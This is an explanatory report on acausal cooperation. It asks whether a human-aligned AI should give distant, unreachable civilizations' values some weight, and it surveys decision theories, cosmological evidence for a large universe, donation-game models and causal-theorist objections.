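# Acausal Cooperation as a Reason for AI to Give Weight to Alien Values

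## The question and the ideas it rests on

Acausal cooperation is mutual benefit between agents that cannot affect or contact each other. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of rational choice, and began with puzzles about people who reason alike in separate rooms. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) extended it to civilizations in parts of the universe that no signal will ever connect, and argued that each has reason to take the others' values into account. If this is right, it bears on what a very powerful AI should do, even one whose only job is to serve human values.

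Suppose humanity builds a human-aligned AI, meaning one that pursues what humans value or would value after reflection, and it comes to control the Milky Way's hundred billion or more stars. A civilization a hundred billion light years away wants the universe to contain as much of a certain kind of music as possible, and the AI has correctly guessed this. In this report, "alien values" means whatever such a civilization, or an AI acting for it, wants the universe to be like. The humans have thought it over and do not care whether aliens get what they want. The two civilizations will never exchange messages. Should the AI set aside even one star in a thousand for the music?

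### Three reasons to give aliens weight

The obvious reason would be direct moral concern, meaning care for aliens or their aims for their own sake. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) describes a related but milder reason: someone who shares a sleeping compartment on a train with people who want the window open may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if strong enough to overrule the others. The case above excludes both reasons by stipulation. If humans turn out to care about aliens, an AI aligned with humans will act on that concern, and explaining why requires no unusual theory of choice.

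An AI might also bargain with aliens it can meet. It could trade with them, sign treaties, or hold back for fear of retaliation. Bostrom thinks that norms among civilizations in physical contact could develop much as norms among humans do. This kind of bargaining can work without moral concern for the other side, but it requires contact, which is impossible with a civilization a hundred billion light years away.

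That leaves acausal cooperation, the subject of the rest of this report. Here the AI gives the music some cooperative weight, which is weight it gives to another's values because doing so is associated with a better result by its own values. The association isn't causal, since nothing the AI does can affect the distant agents. The link could hold in two ways. In evidential cooperation, an agent helps distant agents because its own choice is evidence of what similar agents choose. The full name is evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of the literature gives the older name, multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR). In acausal trade, each side predicts the other and helps only if it predicts help in return.

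### The prisoner's dilemma with a copy

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma two people sit in separate rooms and each chooses, once, to cooperate or to defect. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use these payoffs, with dollars standing for whatever the player cares about:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | $1,000,000 each | You get $0, the other gets $1,001,000 |
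| **You defect** | You get $1,001,000, the other gets $0 | $1,000 each |

Each player cares only about their own total. They play only once, so neither can punish the other later or build a reputation, the two things that often sustain cooperation among selfish people. Defecting pays exactly $1,000 more whatever the other player does, which game theorists describe by saying that defection dominates. So both defect and get $1,000 each, when they would have gotten $1 million each if both had cooperated.

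If the player in the other room is an exact copy of the first, with the same memories, the same information and the same deterministic way of deciding, the two will choose alike. Either both cooperate and get $1 million each, or both defect and get $1,000 each. Yet the dominance argument still applies unchanged, because defecting adds $1,000 to the player's own payoff whatever the copy does.

Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what it causes. Let q be the probability that the copy cooperates. Nothing the player does changes q, so cooperating is worth $1,000,000 × q and defecting is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000. A CDT agent therefore defects for any q. In the phrase of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, cooperating is "auspicious but not efficacious" because it is a good sign that the copy cooperates but does not cause the copy to do so.

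Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by what one should expect to be true given that one does it. Suppose the other player's choice matches one's own with probability p. Cooperating is then worth $1,000,000 × p, and defecting is worth $1,000 × p + $1,001,000 × (1 − p). With an exact copy, p is 1, so cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000. At p = 0.99, the values are $990,000 and $11,000. The break-even point is p = 0.5005, so with payoffs this lopsided an EDT agent will cooperate even with someone who is far from being a copy. This matters for cooperation with aliens, who are not copies of anyone here. Writers on the subject use "correlation" for the degree to which one agent's choice is evidence about another's.

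An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) also cooperates, but for a different reason. It treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function that both players compute, and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) summarizes the theory as "Choose the way you would like all instances of your decision function to behave." Yudkowsky and Soares compare the players to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly, they give the same answer to the same problem, though neither affects the other, and it makes no sense to imagine their answers differing.

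EDT and FDT can lead to different choices when a correlation does not come from shared reasoning. In a standard thought experiment, a lesion makes people like smoking and also gives them cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. An agent following the simple version of EDT doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, because whether it has the lesion doesn't depend on its reasoning.

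Updateless decision theory adds the idea of choosing the policy that looks best before one makes any observations. Oesterheld illustrates it with a perfect predictor who tosses a fair coin. On tails, the predictor asks for $100. On heads, the predictor pays $10,000, but only to someone who would have handed over the $100 on tails. If the coin lands tails, an updateless agent pays, even though it gets nothing in return, because before the toss a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. But choosing policies in advance does not by itself produce cooperation with a copy. As *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* points out, if only physical causes count, the copy's policy does not follow from one's own. The agent also has to treat the two policies as logically linked, or as evidence about each other.

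Even CDT may sometimes support cooperation. In Newcomb's problem, which resembles the game with a copy, a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she predicted that the agent would take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000 behind. CDT agents take both, since their choice can't change what is already in the box. But *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers a predictor who simulates the agent to make her prediction. The agent may then be the simulation, in which case taking only the closed box causes the predictor to fill it.

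Without something like that, the rest of the argument doesn't apply to a CDT agent in charge of the galaxy, because its choice about the music changes nothing it values. Philosophers still disagree about which decision theory is right. Oesterheld holds that cooperation between similar agents works under most non-causal theories, so a proponent of the argument doesn't have to choose one.

### A universe with many civilizations in it

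A thought experiment can assume a copy in the next room, but cooperation with distant civilizations requires that they exist, and astronomers have found none. The argument that they exist relies on the universe probably being much larger than the part telescopes show.

Two places are out of causal reach of each other if no signal from either can ever arrive at the other. This is possible because space is expanding and, in the standard model of cosmology, the expansion keeps accelerating, so some light never reaches distant galaxies. Ord (2021) calculates the limits in *The Edges of Our Universe*. A signal sent from Earth today can eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. Telescopes can in principle see out to 46.4 billion light years, so we can still affect less than 5% of the galaxies in view. Two places more than 62.9 billion light years apart can never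 affect each other, even through a signal sent at the Big Bang. The music-loving civilization is a hundred billion light years away, so it is beyond this limit.

These limits assume that the acceleration continues, and they would need recalculating if it ever stopped. Physicists are less settled about its cause than textbooks suggest. In *Big Mysteries Survey*, Afshordi, Halper and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,675 readers of *Physics Magazine* and members of the American Physical Society. Slightly more of them attributed the acceleration to a field that changes over time (25.9%) than to the cosmological constant that Ord assumes (24.0%).

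The least exotic account of what lies beyond what we can see is an infinite amount of ordinary space. Tegmark (2007), in *The Multiverse Hierarchy*, calls this the simplest and most popular model. He argues that if matter is spread evenly and early conditions varied at random from place to place, everything that can happen does happen somewhere. By his crude estimate, the nearest exact copy of any given reader is about 10^(10^29) metres away, while the most distant visible objects are roughly 4 × 10^26 metres away. The argument for acausal cooperation needs civilizations that reason in similar ways but want different things, so exact copies, which want the same things, don't help. An infinite, uniform universe contains infinitely many such civilizations, however rare life is.

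Whether space is infinite depends partly on its curvature. Positively curved ("closed") space is finite and joins up with itself, like the surface of a sphere. Flat or negatively curved ("open") space is infinite if it is uniform and has no unusual connections, such as those of a doughnut. Measurements show that space is close to flat. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026), which uses a large survey of the universe's expansion, reports curvature consistent with flatness and a mild lean toward open, at the two-sigma level that chance produces about one time in twenty. Data from the Planck satellite alone had leaned toward closed, but *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) treats Planck as the outlier and ties its result to a known anomaly in the same data. No survey can settle the question, because a measurement of finite precision cannot distinguish exactly flat space from space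 that curves very slightly. Even if the universe is finite, Ord reads the evidence as strongly suggesting that it extends well past all the horizons described above. The number of civilizations in a finite universe would, however, depend on how rare life is, which is unknown.

Inflation, the hypothesis that space stretched enormously in its first moments, offers a second route. It would explain why space looks so flat and uniform. In many versions, the stretching always continues somewhere but ends in patches. Each patch is a "bubble" that may be infinite inside and may have its own physical constants, and the space between bubbles grows too fast for anything to cross. The evidence for other bubbles is indirect and will probably stay so, because *Causal structures in cosmology* (2016) concludes that they lie beyond every observational test unless one has collided with ours. Inflation itself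 had the support of a bare majority in the survey by Afshordi and colleagues, and of 44% in an earlier poll that some of the same researchers ran at a specialist conference.

The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is the most contested route. It holds that every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of reality. In the *Big Mysteries* poll, 11% of respondents chose it, as did 15% in a 2025 *Nature* survey of researchers (reprinted in Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*). About 36% in both chose the older Copenhagen interpretation. Bostrom also doubts how much many-worlds would add. If branches count in proportion to their quantum weight, and those with advanced civilizations have little weight, the expected amount of civilization may be no greater than without the theory.

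Any one of these would be enough, so the premise is more likely to be true than any single one of them. For people who remain unsure, Oesterheld argues that someone who gives even odds to a small universe and a large one should mostly plan for the large one. Far more agents there make decisions correlated with their own, so more depends on what they decide. The argument doesn't work for someone who wants average welfare across all of reality to be high, because they have more influence if the universe is small and should plan for that case instead.

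### Universe-wide values

In the game with a copy, the player receives the reward for cooperating as money, but civilizations out of causal reach can't send each other anything. If a distant civilization gives weight to human values, the only benefit is that things there are closer to what humans value, though no human will ever see them. This counts as a benefit only to someone with universe-wide values, meaning someone who cares about what happens everywhere, including in places they can never reach.

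This is compatible with the indifference in the original case. Humans might not care what aliens want but still prefer that happy, humanlike lives exist, no matter where, or that nobody anywhere suffers. A civilization a hundred billion light years away could create such lives or prevent such suffering. Other humans might care only about themselves, their descendants and their own galaxy, and that civilization could do nothing for them.

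A formula from Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, makes the difference plain. For values that simply add up across places, in a universe of n agents, it comes to this in words:

expected utility = what the agent produces for itself + (n − 1) × what it expects a randomly chosen other agent to produce for it

When n is very large, the second part is much larger than the first. But for an agent that cares only about its own region, the second part is zero whatever n is. Such an agent has nothing to gain from acausal cooperation, even if it accepts EDT, believes the universe is infinite and thinks its choices are strongly correlated with those of aliens.

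Cooperation also requires that the other side care about something we can affect. Oesterheld imagines the Namuhs, a species in an unreachable part of reality who have thought hard about decision theory and would otherwise be ideal partners. But they care only about real Namuhs, not simulated ones, and real Namuhs cannot exist under our physical laws. Nothing anyone does here can be good or bad according to their values, so there is no way to cooperate with them.

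Most people probably fall somewhere between the Namuhs and full impartiality. Oesterheld notes that people in rich countries would save a child drowning in a nearby pond but give rather little to strangers far away, and infers that they care somewhat about distant events, but less than about near ones. Discounting distant events this way shrinks the second part of the formula without removing it. We don't know how steeply people would discount events a hundred billion light years away after the reflection that a human-aligned AI is supposed to respect. This is a question about human values, and we can't answer it with physics or decision theory.

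## The argument for cooperating with civilizations one will never meet

### Twenty players who think alike

Oesterheld models the relation between distant civilizations as a "donation game", adapted from Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote about such puzzles in *Scientific American* in 1983. Twenty people receive the same letter, and each must reply with C (cooperate) or D (defect) without contacting the others. A reply of C gives every other player $2, and a reply of D gives the player who sends it $5. According to the letter, the organizer chose the players because they think in similar ways about odd problems like this one. Each player cares only about their own bank balance.

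| | All 19 others cooperate | All 19 others defect |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | $38 | $0 |
| **You defect** | $43 | $5 |

As in the prisoner's dilemma, defecting dominates, and if everyone defects for that reason, everyone gets $5 instead of $38.

For an EDT agent, whether to cooperate depends on how much its choice reveals about the others' choices. Let c be the amount by which cooperating raises the probability that each other player cooperates. Cooperating then raises the expected gift from the other 19 by 19 × $2 × c, or $38c, and costs $5, so it pays when c exceeds 5/38, or about 0.13. For example, it pays if each of the others is 57% likely to cooperate given that the agent cooperates, and 43% likely given that the agent defects.

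A player might hope to get the $43 by settling on the rule "everyone cooperates except me". Oesterheld replies that the reasons that lead Dennis to exempt himself would lead Dana to do the same. Dennis's adopting the rule therefore makes it more likely that the others also exempt themselves.

Hofstadter called this way of reasoning superrationality. In *Metamagical Themas* (1985), he compares the players to two schoolchildren in different states who each divide 507 by 13 and both get 39. If reasoning alone determines what to do in the game, every player reaches the same answer, so either all cooperate or all defect, and the players do better if all cooperate. This version of the argument assumes that the players are perfectly rational and know this about each other. Oesterheld prefers to rely on similarity between the players' ways of deciding, which comes in degrees and doesn't require an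 authority to vouch for anyone's rationality.

Hofstadter ran a prisoner's dilemma with twenty friends for real money. Each pair of players got $3 each if both cooperated and $1 each if both defected, and a defector paired with a cooperator got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Universal cooperation would have paid each player $57, and universal defection $19. He expected most of them to cooperate, but fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six cooperators got $15 each. At least two of the six had reasons unrelated to superrationality. One flipped a coin, and another didn't want to be recorded in a magazine as a defector.

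These payoffs favored cooperation less than those in Oesterheld's version. Another player cooperates with probability q if one defects and q + c if one cooperates. Cooperating therefore earns an average of 3(q + c) per opponent and defecting earns 1 + 4q, so cooperating is better only if c exceeds (1 + q)/3. This threshold is at least 1/3, and about 0.43 if q is 0.3.

One of the defectors, Scott Buresh, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time. He assumed that he was typical and predicted that about a third of the players would cooperate, which was close to the actual 30%. He then treated that number as fixed and worked out that defecting paid more, as it does for any fixed number of cooperators. So he treated his own leanings, but not his final choice, as evidence about what the others would do. People can agree that choices are correlated and still disagree about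 whether that is a reason to cooperate.

Language models show a similar split. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told models how similar their partner in such a game was to them. In one sample answer at 80% similarity, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 calculated that cooperating was worth 1.6 points and defecting 1.4, and cooperated. In another at 80%, it reasoned that both players would see that defecting dominates, and defected. It gave much the same reason for defecting in a sample at 100%. Evidently, a player can know that its partner reasons as it does without knowing which conclusion they will both reach.

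### From the letter to the universe

Suppose a postal worker who has read the other players' replies tells you that 18 of the 19 have defected. Your own choice is now almost no new evidence about theirs, so c falls to nearly zero and an EDT agent defects. Oesterheld thinks that life on Earth is mostly like this. We usually have better evidence about what people will do than our own choices, and we can reward or punish them later, so superrationality seldom matters between people on Earth. But we can't get news from a civilization a hundred billion light years away, so what we would do in its place is some of the little evidence we have about what it will do.

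Oesterheld's argument for cooperating with such civilizations needs five premises:

1. Very many agents exist beyond our causal reach.
2. Some of them reason enough like us that our choices are evidence about theirs.
3. They do not all value the same things.
4. They care about what happens in distant places, and so do we.
5. Each can sometimes help the others' aims at little cost to its own.

If all five are true, the universe contains an enormous donation game. An agent that adopts a policy of helping others when doing so takes few resources should expect more agents elsewhere to have adopted the same policy, and some of them will be helping its aims. That expectation is a reason to act under EDT but not under CDT.

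The argument assumes that many distant agents exist, which depends on cosmology, and that they care about faraway places, which depends on whether their values are universe-wide. The similarity premise is the most disputed of the three. The first two need some explanation here.

Civilizations need differing values to have anything to trade. Some moral realists expect any rational agent to arrive at the same moral truths, in which case good reasoners might all end up with the same values. Oesterheld doubts this, because a decision theory is about how to pursue aims and leaves open which aims to have. He imagines a donation game for twenty sadists in which the prize is hours of torturing someone. If their choices are correlated, superrational reasoning leads them to cooperate and so win more hours of torturing, but it doesn't make them kinder.

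One of his examples shows how an agent can do a lot for another's values while giving up little by its own. A woman cares only about reducing involuntary suffering and lives in a world that has almost none left. She can reduce it a little further, which is worth 1 unit by her values, or build a flourishing society with art, science and friendship, which is worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who care about such things. In another part of the universe, someone who cares about art has already made her world about as interesting as it can be, but has ignored its wars, loneliness and animal suffering. She could relieve much of that without giving up much of the art. Each gains about 100 if they help each other, compared with about 1 if each pursues only her own aim. A human-aligned AI would be in the same position as the suffering reducer if its last few stars added little by human values but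 a lot by the values of the civilization that wants music.

Such bargains can arise because the first resources spent on an aim usually achieve more than later ones. Treutlein models this with returns that grow with the square root of spending. Suppose two civilizations each have 100 units of resources. If each spends everything on its own aim, each aim gets √100 = 10. If each splits its resources evenly between the two aims, each aim gets √50 from each civilization, or about 14.1 in total, which is 41% more.

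This only works if returns diminish separately in each place. Someone who thinks the billionth happy life in a galaxy is worth as much as the first gains nothing from an even split. Oesterheld gives the example of a queen who wants paperclips and a king who wants staples, each with a hundred tons of steel. Any steel one uses for the other's product is steel they can't use for their own, so they have no reason to cooperate. He expects pure cases like this to be rare, because some regions will be better suited to one aim than another, and because one project can often serve two aims, as when a society is both happy and virtuous. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't show how large the gains would be. They could be huge for a value system whose needs can be met with few resources, but slight for one that wants as much as possible of a single thing.

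### When helping others pays

Oesterheld derives a condition for an idealized case. Suppose n agents make perfectly correlated decisions, so that all do whatever one does. Each can produce s units of benefit for its own aims, or b units for each of k others it picks at random.

If all of them serve themselves, each gets s. If all of them help, any given helper has a k/n chance of picking any given agent. There are n helpers, so each agent can expect n × (k/n) × b = kb. Helping is therefore better when

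k × b > s

The result does not depend on the number of agents. In the suffering reducer's case, k is 1, b is 100 and s is 1, so she should build the flourishing society. In the donation game, k is 19, b is $2 and s is $5, so a perfectly correlated player should cooperate, because 19 × $2 is $38, which is more than $5.

Under this rule, an agent gives its own aims no priority. If it can do slightly more for a stranger's values than for its own, it should help the stranger. Even an agent with no moral concern for strangers should do this, for the sake of its own values. The rule requires the agents' situations to be highly symmetric. All the agents must face the same choice, helping one must neither help nor harm the rest, and each must be equally easy to help from elsewhere. There must also be a common scale for comparing benefits to different value systems. Oesterheld calls these assumptions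 unrealistic and offers the calculation as an illustration. If some agents have far more to give than others, it isn't obvious how they should share the gains.

Perfect correlation is the easiest assumption to relax. For two agents who can each help the other, Oesterheld finds that b must exceed s/c, where c is again how much one agent's cooperation raises the probability that the other cooperates. If each is 80% likely to do whatever the other does, c is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so helping must do more than 5/3 as much good as serving oneself.

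### Help that nobody returns

The agents in this derivation choose at random whom to help, regardless of who helps them, and each benefits because the others do the same. Oesterheld concludes that superrational cooperation, unlike most ordinary cooperation, requires no reciprocity.

He shows this with a series of games. In one, the donation circle, six players each choose between adding $5 to the next player's payoff and adding $2 to their own. If they played many rounds, each could in principle reward or punish the player before them through the players in between, but the chain would break if one player failed to pass the treatment on. If the players' decisions are correlated, a single round is enough and the length of the circle doesn't matter. With these payoffs, a player does better in expectation by cooperating if this raises the probability that the player before them cooperates by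 more than 0.4 (c > 0.4).

The donation ladder has the same payoffs but puts the players in a long line, where the first has nobody to receive from and the last has nobody to give to. Giving can't cause a player to receive anything in return, even if the game is repeated. But a player who doesn't know their place in the line almost certainly has a predecessor reasoning about the same problem, so the argument for cooperating is as strong as it was in the circle.

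Cooperation is harder to sustain if the players learn their positions. The first knows that nobody can help her, so she defects. The second works this out and defects too, and so on down the line. Updateless agents would still cooperate, since that was the best policy before they knew their positions. Oesterheld applies the same idea to a powerful civilization that comes across a primitive one and could easily take its resources. The powerful civilization has a reason not to take them if stronger civilizations may exist that face the same choice about it. A civilization that knew it was the strongest would be in the first player's position, and would have this reason only if it were updateless.

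This means the AI with a galaxy to allocate doesn't need partners who can return its help. It might help a civilization that can't serve human values, because doing so is evidence that others, whose values the AI can't serve, are helping humans. It would also gain nothing from token gestures. In ordinary cooperation, looking helpful can be enough, because others respond to what they see. Here no one can see what the AI does, and if it makes only a token effort, that is evidence that agents like it are doing the same.

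### A billion weak correlations

Aliens' decisions are presumably much less correlated with ours than those of people who receive the same letter. Suppose c is only 1%. If the suffering reducer's benefit to others shrinks in proportion, her 100 units are worth just 1 to her own aim. She gave up 1 unit, so she breaks even.

Oesterheld answers that the universe contains a great many agents. Suppose that 99.99% of them are not correlated with us, perhaps because they have never heard of superrationality, and that this leaves only a billion who are. If our cooperation raises the probability that each of those cooperates by one percentage point, we should expect 10 million more cooperators.

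The large number of agents helps because many of them can share one aim. In the donation game, a gift to one player's bank account is worth nothing to the rest, but when agents have universe-wide values, a reduction in suffering anywhere is a gain for everyone who wants less suffering. Suppose the billion agents divide evenly among 1,000 value systems and face choices like the suffering reducer's. If each cooperator helps one other value system at random, about 10,000 of the 10 million extra cooperators will reduce suffering, by 100 units each, for a total of a million units.

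The loss is also larger than the 1 unit she gives up herself, because her choice is evidence about the million agents who share her aim. If they too become 1% more likely to help others, 10,000 of them each give up a unit. The gain is then 1,000,000 and the loss 10,001, which is almost exactly the original ratio of 100 to 1. Treutlein's general condition for gains from trade also includes these losses. It compares what other kinds of agent provide with what one's own kind gives up, weighting each by how common one believes that kind to be.

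If c were 0.1% instead, the gain would be 100,000 and the loss 1,001, so the ratio would hardly change. With enough agents, then, weak correlation isn't a problem as long as it is equally weak for everyone, but it is if agents who share our values are much more correlated with us than agents who don't. In this example, cooperation would no longer be worthwhile if their correlation with us were about a hundred times stronger. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, thinks a large difference is plausible.

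Some of the help will go to free riders, who benefit without cooperating. They can ruin ordinary cooperation, because others stop contributing when they notice the free riding. Here they defect whatever we do, so their choices add the same value whether or not we cooperate, and Oesterheld concludes that their number is irrelevant.

Free riders do no harm if they want the same things as cooperators, since the same help serves both. But if most value systems had no cooperators among their holders, and we couldn't tell which, most of the help would be wasted. If only one act in 10,000 were useful, the suffering reducer's bargain would fail. Oesterheld allows cooperators to exclude agents who don't cooperate superrationally at all, and a cooperator loses nothing by this if others adopt the same exclusion. He advises against anything stricter, such as excluding agents who can't help in return,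 because an agent that looks for convenient exclusions has reason to expect that others are looking for ways to exclude it.

Oesterheld argues that a cooperator, unlike the victim of Pascal's mugging, will almost certainly get something. The two cases may sound alike because cooperation multiplies a tiny influence by a vast number of agents. In the mugging, a stranger promises an astronomical reward in exchange for your wallet, and expected-value reasoning seems to recommend handing it over even though the promise is almost certainly false. Oesterheld compares cooperation instead to a box of a million balls. If each ball independently has a one in a thousand chance of being blue, you can be confident that the box contains quite a few blue balls. Similarly, suppose that none of the billion agents would otherwise have cooperated and each now has an independent 1% chance of doing so. The expected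 number of cooperators is then 10 million and the standard deviation is only about 3,100, so the chance of getting fewer than 9.9 million is negligible.

The reply assumes that each agent's chance of following our lead is independent of the others'. If there were instead a 1% chance that all billion agents follow our lead and a 99% chance that none do, the expected number would still be 10 million, but cooperating would very probably gain us nothing. Some doubts about the argument apply to all the agents together in this way. If the universe is small, or if evidence about distant choices is no reason to act, the case fails for all billion at once. Oesterheld makes an exception for people who are sceptical of the underlying assumptions. His reply works for someone who finds the premises likely but thinks that each alien's choice is only weakly correlated with ours. Someone who gives the whole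 argument a 1% chance of being right, and cooperates because the stakes are so large, is still in much the same position as the man handing over his wallet.

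## Whether evidence about distant choices is a reason to act

Everything so far assumes that if an AI's choice is evidence about what distant agents do, the AI has a reason to take that evidence into account. Causal decision theorists deny this. If they are right, the number of correlated civilizations doesn't matter, because giving the music a star would be a sign of good things elsewhere without causing them. Their view is common. Oesterheld cites a survey of professional philosophers, published in 2014, in which about 30% favored taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as causal decision theory recommends, and about 20% favored taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favor taking both.

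### The case for keeping the star

Each distant civilization either gives weight to human values or doesn't, and nothing the AI does with a star here will change that. If the civilizations are helping, humans get that help even if the AI keeps the star. If they aren't, giving the star away gains nothing. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) defends the same dominance argument in Newcomb's problem with an image from Robert Nozick, who first discussed the problem in print. A friend who can see into the closed box, but may not speak, hopes you will take both boxes whatever is inside. In the same way, an observer who could see the whole universe and wanted only what humans want would hope that the AI keeps the star.

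The usual reply is to ask causal theorists why they aren't rich, since most people who take one box leave with $1 million and most who take both leave with $1,000. Neal argues that this reply fails in the prisoner's dilemma. If people from one population play in random pairs, cooperators and defectors meet the same mix of partners, and with payoffs like those in Newcomb's problem, cooperators end up $1,000 poorer on average. Defectors also did better in Hofstadter's contest. Cooperators can end up richer if people play only within their own group and some groups are more cooperative than others. But then they are richer because of the group they belong to, which they didn't choose. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, also denies that evidentialists' winnings in Newcomb problems vindicate EDT, because their success doesn't generalize to other problems.

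An evidentialist can accept Neal's arithmetic. An agent facing the choice for the first time doesn't know how cooperative its group is, and its own choice may be the best evidence it will get. Both sides agree that an agent's choice to cooperate is evidence that its group is cooperative, but they disagree about whether that is a reason to make the sacrifice cooperation requires.

The causal position looks least plausible when the agents are exact copies. *Can you control the past?* describes two copies of a deterministic program, light years apart, that receive exactly the same inputs and so always write the same thing on their whiteboards. It would be odd for either copy to treat what the other writes as fixed while it is still deciding what to write. But aliens aren't copies, so this example supports cooperating with them only if the reason to cooperate weakens gradually as similarity decreases.

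Rejecting the dominance principle wouldn't settle the matter either. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells use counterexamples to argue that the principle is false. They still defend taking both boxes, but from a different principle about how rational choice relates to the value one actually gets.

### Avoiding a symptom

Causal theorists also argue that acting on correlations leads to absurd medical decisions. Oesterheld discusses an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky in which a gene makes people chew gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses. Gum itself protects against the abscesses:

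| | Has the gene | Lacks the gene |
|---|---|---|
| **Chews gum** | 89% die | 8% die |
| **Doesn't chew gum** | 99% die | 11% die |

Most chewers have the gene and most other people don't, so roughly nine in ten chewers die of abscesses, compared with one in ten non-chewers. An agent that went by those overall figures would refuse gum to avoid a bad sign, even though gum would protect it whether or not it had the gene. The causal theorist thinks an AI that gives up a star for the music is doing the same thing.

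One of Oesterheld's two replies is that the correlations have different sources. The gene causes the decision, whereas two agents who run the same decision algorithm logically must reach the same answer. Several decision theories treat the cases differently for this reason, and an agent following one of them chews the gum and also cooperates with its copies.

The other reply is that even an EDT agent may chew the gum. The gene presumably works by giving people a craving. Someone who notices that they have the craving, or that they don't, already knows whatever they could infer about the gene from their behavior. If they then read the study and decide by applying EDT, their decision gives them no further evidence about the gene. Philosophers call this the tickle defence. Oesterheld compares the decision to a wet lawn, which is no evidence of rain if you know that the sprinkler has been on.

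Both replies fit the general rule in Oesterheld's paper that doing something for a reason is no evidence about people who don't have that reason. If Anna bandages her arm to stop it bleeding, she doesn't learn that people are generally inclined to bandage things. Likewise, an AI that cooperates because of an argument about correlated choices learns nothing about aliens who have never considered that argument or have rejected it.

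But the tickle defence may also rule out acausal cooperation. Suppose the AI notices that it is inclined to cooperate and concludes that similar aliens probably are too. If this inclination already gives it all the evidence that its final choice would, an EDT agent would keep the star. Scott Buresh reasoned this way in Hofstadter's contest. Some philosophers welcome the result, since it would reconcile EDT with CDT. However, *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) examines one such attempt and finds that, although it makes the evidentialist take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, it needs questionable assumptions to reconcile the theories in another standard case.

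In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed replies that two players may share a way of deliberating. An agent can know all its beliefs, desires and inclinations and still not know what it will decide until it finishes deliberating. Its decision is therefore still evidence about the other player's decision.

Neal uses the same idea against EDT, with a lesion that affects how people deliberate. In his example, everyone wants to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless. The lesion causes cancer and also makes people adopt a decision rule that tells them to smoke. There is no craving to notice beforehand, so deciding to smoke is evidence of having the lesion. Neal thinks that one should smoke anyway, and asks how an evidentialist who would smoke in the ordinary version could justify abstaining in this one.

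Appealing to logical correlation answers Neal only for people whose decision theory distinguishes between sources of correlation. EDT doesn't, so someone who would cooperate with aliens purely because of EDT should probably accept the uncomfortable but coherent conclusion that they would abstain in Neal's case.

In another of Neal's cases, what EDT recommends depends on whom a choice is evidence about. A conscientious voter supports the liberal candidate, though most conscientious people support the conservative. She regards her decision to vote as evidence about turnout among conscientious people but not among others. Voting would therefore be a sign that more of her opponents are voting, so EDT gives her a reason to stay at home, which Neal finds bizarre.

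### A bet on the past

CDT also has implausible consequences. In a case due to Ahmed, you are almost certain that deterministic laws govern the world. A slip of paper describes a possible state of the world in the distant past. If the description, H, is true, then the laws guarantee that you will take the first of two bets. If it is false, they guarantee that you will take the second. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, gives these payoffs:

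| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| **First bet** | win $1 | lose $10 |
| **Second bet** | win $10 | lose $1 |

Let h be the probability that H is true. Nothing you do now affects the distant past, so a CDT agent uses the same h for both bets. The first is worth h − 10(1 − h), or 11h − 10 dollars, and the second is worth 10h − (1 − h), or 11h − 1. The second is better by $9 whatever h is, so the agent takes it. But if it takes the second bet, H is almost certainly false, so it almost certainly loses $1. An EDT agent takes the first bet and almost certainly wins $1.

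McNamara favors CDT but calls its recommendation here absurd, while others accept it. In a passage McNamara quotes, Adam Elga, also a causal theorist, points out that the argument for the second bet is the same as the argument for taking both boxes, so anyone persuaded by one is under pressure to accept the other. McNamara instead revises CDT. When we ask what would have happened if someone had chosen differently, we hold some facts fixed, and he argues that which ones depends on the context. His version of CDT recommends the winning bet and still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* revises CDT differently, so that its followers bet sensibly on the laws of nature.

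Ahmed's case shows that it can be right to act on evidence about something one can't affect. But in his case, the laws of nature guarantee that the choice matches the past. The AI's choice about the music doesn't guarantee what aliens choose, unless they are exact copies of it. So someone could take the winning bet in Ahmed's case and still keep the star. I think the case is a serious problem for standard CDT but only weak support for cooperating with aliens.

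EDT agents can lose money too. A "Dutch book" is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) constructs one for an EDT agent who forgets earlier bets, and shows that it also works against two similar agents who bet from a joint account without communicating. The paper suggests that EDT may be safe where a choice is evidence about something other than similar decisions. Cooperation with aliens relies on evidence about similar decisions, so that exception doesn't cover it. But the Dutch book requires agents with a shared aim, so it bears more directly on how the AI coordinates with agents that share its values than on how it treats the musical civilization.

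### The evidentialist's wager

Someone who finds CDT more convincing might still act on EDT. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2019) argue that an altruistic agent who is unsure which theory is right should usually do this, because much more is at stake if EDT is correct.

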